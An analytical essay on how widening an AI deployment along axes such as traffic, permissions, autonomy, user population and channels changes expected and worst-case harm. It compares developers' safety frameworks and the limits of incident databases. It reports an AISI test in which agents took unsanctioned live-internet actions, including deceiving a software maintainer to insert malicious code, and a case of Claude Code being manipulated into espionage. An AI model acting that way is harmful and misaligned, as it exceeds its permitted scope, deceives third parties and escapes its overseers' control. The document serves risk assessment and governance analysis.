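Which step raises risk most can depend on which meaning of risk is used. For the energy supplier's assistant, handling ten times as many refunds may add the most expected harm, although each error is as small as before. Raising the refund limit from €50 to €50,000 makes the worst error a thousand times larger, even if such errors are too rare to change the weekly average much. Letting the assistant open new accounts makes identity fraud possible for the first time. Selling it through a price-comparison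 site may do little harm but still hide much of what customers experience.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a similar distinction among model capabilities. A "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a "Critical" one introduces a qualitatively new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before deploying a model with High capability, and also during development if the capability is Critical.

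### The same steps in a different order

An invented case shows how far the ranking depends on the starting point. An assistant handles one million uses a week and fails in 1 of every 100,000. Each failure would cost $1,000, and people or safeguards recover 90% of that. Expected harm, n × p × s × (1 − r), is then

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 × $1,000 × 0.1 = $1,000 a week

The table shows what happens when the developer widens the deployment, first from this starting point and then from one where recovery is 99.9%.

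| Change | Expected weekly harm, starting at 90% recovery | Expected weekly harm, starting at 99.9% recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $10 |
| Ten times the traffic | $10,000 | $100 |
| Recovery falls to 50% | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Permission to act on assets worth 100 times more | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Wider permission and 50% recovery | $500,000 | $500,000 |

If recovery starts at 90%, widening the permission is by far the most harmful single change, and losing recovery is the least harmful. If recovery starts at 99.9%, losing it does the most harm.

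The increase in traffic multiplies harm by 10 and the increase in assets multiplies it by 100, from either starting point. Losing recovery multiplies harm by at most 1/(1 − r), where r is the initial recovery rate. That limit is 10 at 90% recovery and 1,000 at 99.9%.

Increasing traffic can also change risk the most. If the service grows from one million uses a week to one billion, with recovery still at 90%, expected harm reaches $1 million a week, ten times as much as with the wider permission. There is no natural way to equate a unit of traffic with a unit of permission, so we can't say whether autonomy matters more than volume without specifying how much each increases.

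The axes rank differently again by their effect on the worst week. If a bad update made every use fail and nobody recovered anything, the loss would be n × s, or $1 billion. Ten times the traffic would raise it to $10 billion, and the wider permission would raise it to $100 billion. Weaker recovery would make no difference, because this scenario already assumes no recovery.

### Autonomy and permissions first

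Autonomy and permissions belong first mainly because they can affect p, s and r together. An agent that takes more steps has more chances to go wrong, wider permissions let each mistake do more damage, and there may be nobody watching who could step in. Liu and colleagues cite an account by Chan and colleagues in which the likelihood and severity of harm both increase with the agency people give a system. Wider permissions also create new kinds of harm, even without an attacker.

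The argument is stronger for permissions than for autonomy. Giving an agent access to assets worth 100 times more can raise s a hundredfold, no matter who approves its actions. Removing the approver adds only the harm the approver was preventing, which may be small. In Anthropic's auto mode experiment, the software that replaced human approvers blocked far more of the dangerous commands than they did.

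### Population first, for dangerous knowledge

A model's permissions matter much less when the danger is what a user might learn from it, because a person can carry out the harmful act. For example, a chat model with no tools could cross OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry, which concerns whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

Suppose that each use of the assistant also has a one-in-a-trillion chance of helping someone carry out an attack that does $1 billion of damage, none of it recoverable. At one million uses a week, this adds

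1,000,000 × 10⁻¹² × $1 billion = $1,000 a week

which is as much as all the ordinary failures in the original case. No pilot could distinguish a chance that small from one a thousand times larger, which would add $1 million a week. If the vetted users include nobody who would attempt such an attack, nearly all of this risk arrives when the developer opens the service to the public.

Both leading American developers restrict who can use their models as a safeguard. OpenAI lists "trust-based access" among the claims that can support a deployment, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows trusted users to be exempted from some of its filters. But this reasoning applies only to models that can provide dangerous information that is hard to find elsewhere. Opening a weak model to the public may cause many errors, such as mistaken refunds, but add almost no risk of catastrophe.

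### Channels first, for loss of sight

Adding a new channel may cause little extra harm and still reduce the developer's knowledge more than any other kind of widening. When half of the energy supplier's conversations came through the price-comparison site, the average harm calculated from the supplier's own records was less than a third of the true average.

The supplier would then base every later decision on a figure that is far too low, and might approve a wider permission because its records look good. Publishing a model's weights is the extreme case.

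How much information a developer loses by deploying through a partner depends on their arrangement. A developer could learn more from a hospital that investigates every complaint and reports the results than from its own app. Channels are therefore hard to rank as a class, but a partner that shares incident data is preferable to one that doesn't.

### Volume first, for slow social harms

Increasing volume seems to add the least risk if harm comes in separate incidents, but some harm may be spread across many conversations. A popular chatbot could make people slightly more confident in their mistakes, or make their opinions slightly more alike, without any single conversation being a failure. At a billion conversations a week, harm costing one cent per conversation would total $10 million, 20 times the highest figure in the table above.

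The weakness of this argument is its assumption that the average conversation does a cent of harm. Nobody knows whether it does a cent of harm or a cent of good, and any good would also add up over a billion conversations.

Developers' rules for severe risks are also a poor fit for slow harms. OpenAI tracks a capability under its 2025 framework only if the severe harm would be immediate, or inevitable because no remedy is feasible. It moved persuasion out of the framework that year. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how it complies with Californian and EU law. It thinks monitoring after deployment may handle such risks better than testing beforehand.

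Monitoring may be the only way to detect a small effect on a very large number of people. But by then those people are already using the chatbot, and without a holdback group the developer would struggle to separate the chatbot's influence from everything else that changes people's opinions.

### Whether any general ranking exists

The remaining position is that which axis changes risk most depends on context. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that what a frontier system can do depends on its context, prompting, tool integrations and interactions with other systems. The axes also interact. In the energy supplier's case, removing the clerk did little harm when only staff used the assistant, but a great deal when the public used it.

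Liu and colleagues don't rank their twelve risk dimensions either, and they want users to reassess an agent whenever its capabilities, tools or deployment context change.

This seems right about AI systems in general. It's less helpful to a manager who has to decide what to test next month, and who can often rank a few planned steps even with very rough estimates. For example, suppose the developer in the dollar example estimates by how much each step would multiply expected harm:

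| Planned step | Lowest plausible multiple | Highest plausible multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker recovery | 2 | 8 |
| Ten times the traffic | 10 | 40 |
| Assets worth 100 times more | 50 | 200 |
| Opening to the public | 1 | 1,000 |

The estimate for traffic goes above 10 because reviewers may fall behind, and the estimate for assets goes above 100 because more valuable targets may attract attackers. Despite the uncertainty, access to more valuable assets clearly adds more expected harm than ten times the traffic, which adds more than weaker recovery. Opening the deployment to the public could rank first or last.

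More evidence would help most on public access, so the developer might spend its testing budget on hiring testers to attack the system. Each estimate is for one step taken alone, so the developer would need a separate estimate for any pair of steps that could interact.

### What incident databases can show

Ranking the axes from experience would be better, but public databases of AI incidents are poorly suited to this. They contain mostly press reports and rarely record how often people used the systems involved.

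Incident counts can't show which kind of deployment is riskier unless we also know how much each kind is used. Suppose a database lists 300 incidents with chatbots and 60 with agents that act by themselves. If people had 10 billion chatbot sessions and 100 million agent sessions, the rates are 0.03 and 0.6 incidents per million sessions, so agents have 20 times as many incidents per session. If there were instead 6 billion agent sessions, the agent rate is 0.01 per million, and chatbots have three times as many incidents per session.

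Reporting is also uneven. A talking toy that discusses sex with testers makes the news, but a company may tell nobody when its agent deletes a folder. The number of entries could grow because of more harm, more use or more interest from journalists.

Even with perfect reporting, someone has to decide which axis an incident belongs to. Liu and colleagues describe a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Claude Code into running espionage operations against roughly 30 targets, and the agent carried out around 80–90% of the attack by itself. This could be classified as a failure to keep out malicious users or as a result of the agent's high autonomy or its tools. The attack probably required all three, so a count of incidents by axis would mostly reflect the rules used to classify them.

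Incident databases are much better evidence about new kinds of harm than about expected harm. One well-documented case proves that a harm can happen, however many uses there were, and often shows how. The worst possible harm must also be at least as bad as the worst on record. To estimate expected harm, researchers would need developers to publish usage counts broken down by channel, permissions and level of supervision.

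### Nineteen actions in 122 test runs

Unlike incident databases, a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, includes a count of uses. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs in which AI agents worked on a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organizations. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, partly by deceiving one of its maintainers.

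A human reviewer caught the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI explains the deception as an attempt to complete the task.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

This initially looks like strong evidence for ranking autonomy and permissions first. Agents with internet access and no one approving their actions targeted strangers, even though the only users were professional testers and the volume was tiny.

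But AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests and actions. Internet access was on and the classifiers were off throughout, so it is impossible to tell from these data how much each setting contributed, or how many of the 19 actions the classifiers would have stopped.

An agent can't act on the live internet without a connection to it, so internet access was necessary for all 19 actions. Whether access alone would have been enough, with the classifiers on, is still unknown. AISI could find out by giving agents a simulated internet and running the same tasks with and without classifiers.

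Other conditions contributed. Errors in some prompts led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope, although agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The actions began on 25 July, but general security monitoring didn't raise the alarm until the morning of 28 July, the last day. AISI then stopped everything within about an hour.

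The rate of 10 in 122, or 8%, is weak evidence about ordinary use. Most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. One agent also left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the 10 runs aren't independent. AISI isn't certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. The gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is large, but the faulty prompts could explain part of it if they weren't spread evenly across the models.

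The incident also suggests that limiting access to trusted users does not necessarily make an envelope narrow. AISI could switch off the classifiers because developers trusted it as a testing partner. Vetting kept criminals out, but it also led to the removal of a safeguard that might have restrained the model.

### How developers' frameworks treat wider access

Developers could show which axes worry them most by requiring a new safety review for some expansions but not others. Their published frameworks do this only partly. These frameworks focus on catastrophic risks and tie most deadlines to stages in a model's life. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes a typical schedule of evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment.

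OpenAI's 2025 framework comes closest to a rule about widening. A significant change in an existing model's deployment conditions can require a new review if the change makes the model's safety reports "no longer reasonably applicable". OpenAI's examples are allowing fine-tuning (further training by customers), releasing the weights and adding significant new features. The examples don't include adding users, countries or traffic.

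OpenAI has since gone further. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to outside users. At each stage, OpenAI checks whether the protections are sufficient for the model's "capabilities and access". Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also records foreseeable conditions in which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold. This record could work like the scope of a safety case if it named particular steps. The 2025 framework may soon be out of date, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version.

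Anthropic relies more on scheduled reports. Version 3.4 of its policy, effective 8 July 2026, commits it to a Risk Report every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, or finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed. Giving an existing public model more users or more autonomy doesn't by itself trigger a separate analysis. Anthropic also commits to reporting noteworthy changes in its safeguards, generally in the next Risk Report, and to trying to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing risk.

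One of Anthropic's thresholds depends on the deployment envelope. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets" and a moderate capacity to act autonomously and covertly. A model could cross this threshold without retraining if a government gave it access to enough important systems.

| Change to an existing model | OpenAI, 2025 framework | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
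|---|---|---|
| More traffic | Not among the examples that can trigger a review | Heavy reliance on a system is part of one threshold |
| Wider population | Vetting users can count as a safeguard | Trusted users can be exempt from some filters |
| New country | Not among the examples | No separate analysis |
| New features | Significant ones can trigger a review | No separate analysis |
| More autonomy or permissions | Restricted permissions can count as a safeguard | Access to sensitive assets is part of one threshold |
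| New channel | Fine-tuning or released weights can trigger a review | A responsible officer reviews major deployment contracts |

Google DeepMind also bases its framework on model capabilities, with thresholds called critical capability levels. Its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't specify autonomy, tool access or scale, so an outsider couldn't tell which later change would invalidate the case.

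A good argument for concentrating on new models is that testing them can, in effect, test many widening steps in advance. OpenAI tries to test each new model under conditions close to the widest envelope, with the most capable settings, the best available tools and almost no refusals. If a model can't help a novice make a weapon under those conditions, opening it to another country won't change that.

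This works only while the model stays below the threshold. Once a model crosses it, as OpenAI concluded Astra had, safety depends on the safeguards, and how well they work depends on who the users are, which channel they come through and what the model can access. OpenAI also treats the results of any single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use it.

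AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models. The same access became more dangerous as models improved, and by its own account AISI didn't revisit its judgment quickly enough. The risk of a deployment should therefore be reviewed when the model changes as well as when its permissions do.

Vague wording makes it hard to predict what any of these frameworks would require. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria that they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The scores measure written commitments rather than what companies do, and Anthropic has rewritten its policy since.

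They criticized phrases such as "as appropriate" for leaving important decisions to the company. OpenAI's rule about "significant" changes has this weakness, because the company's own Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. A rule could instead require a review before a model gets any tool that can move money, or each time its weekly users double. That rule would be cruder but much easier for an outsider to check.
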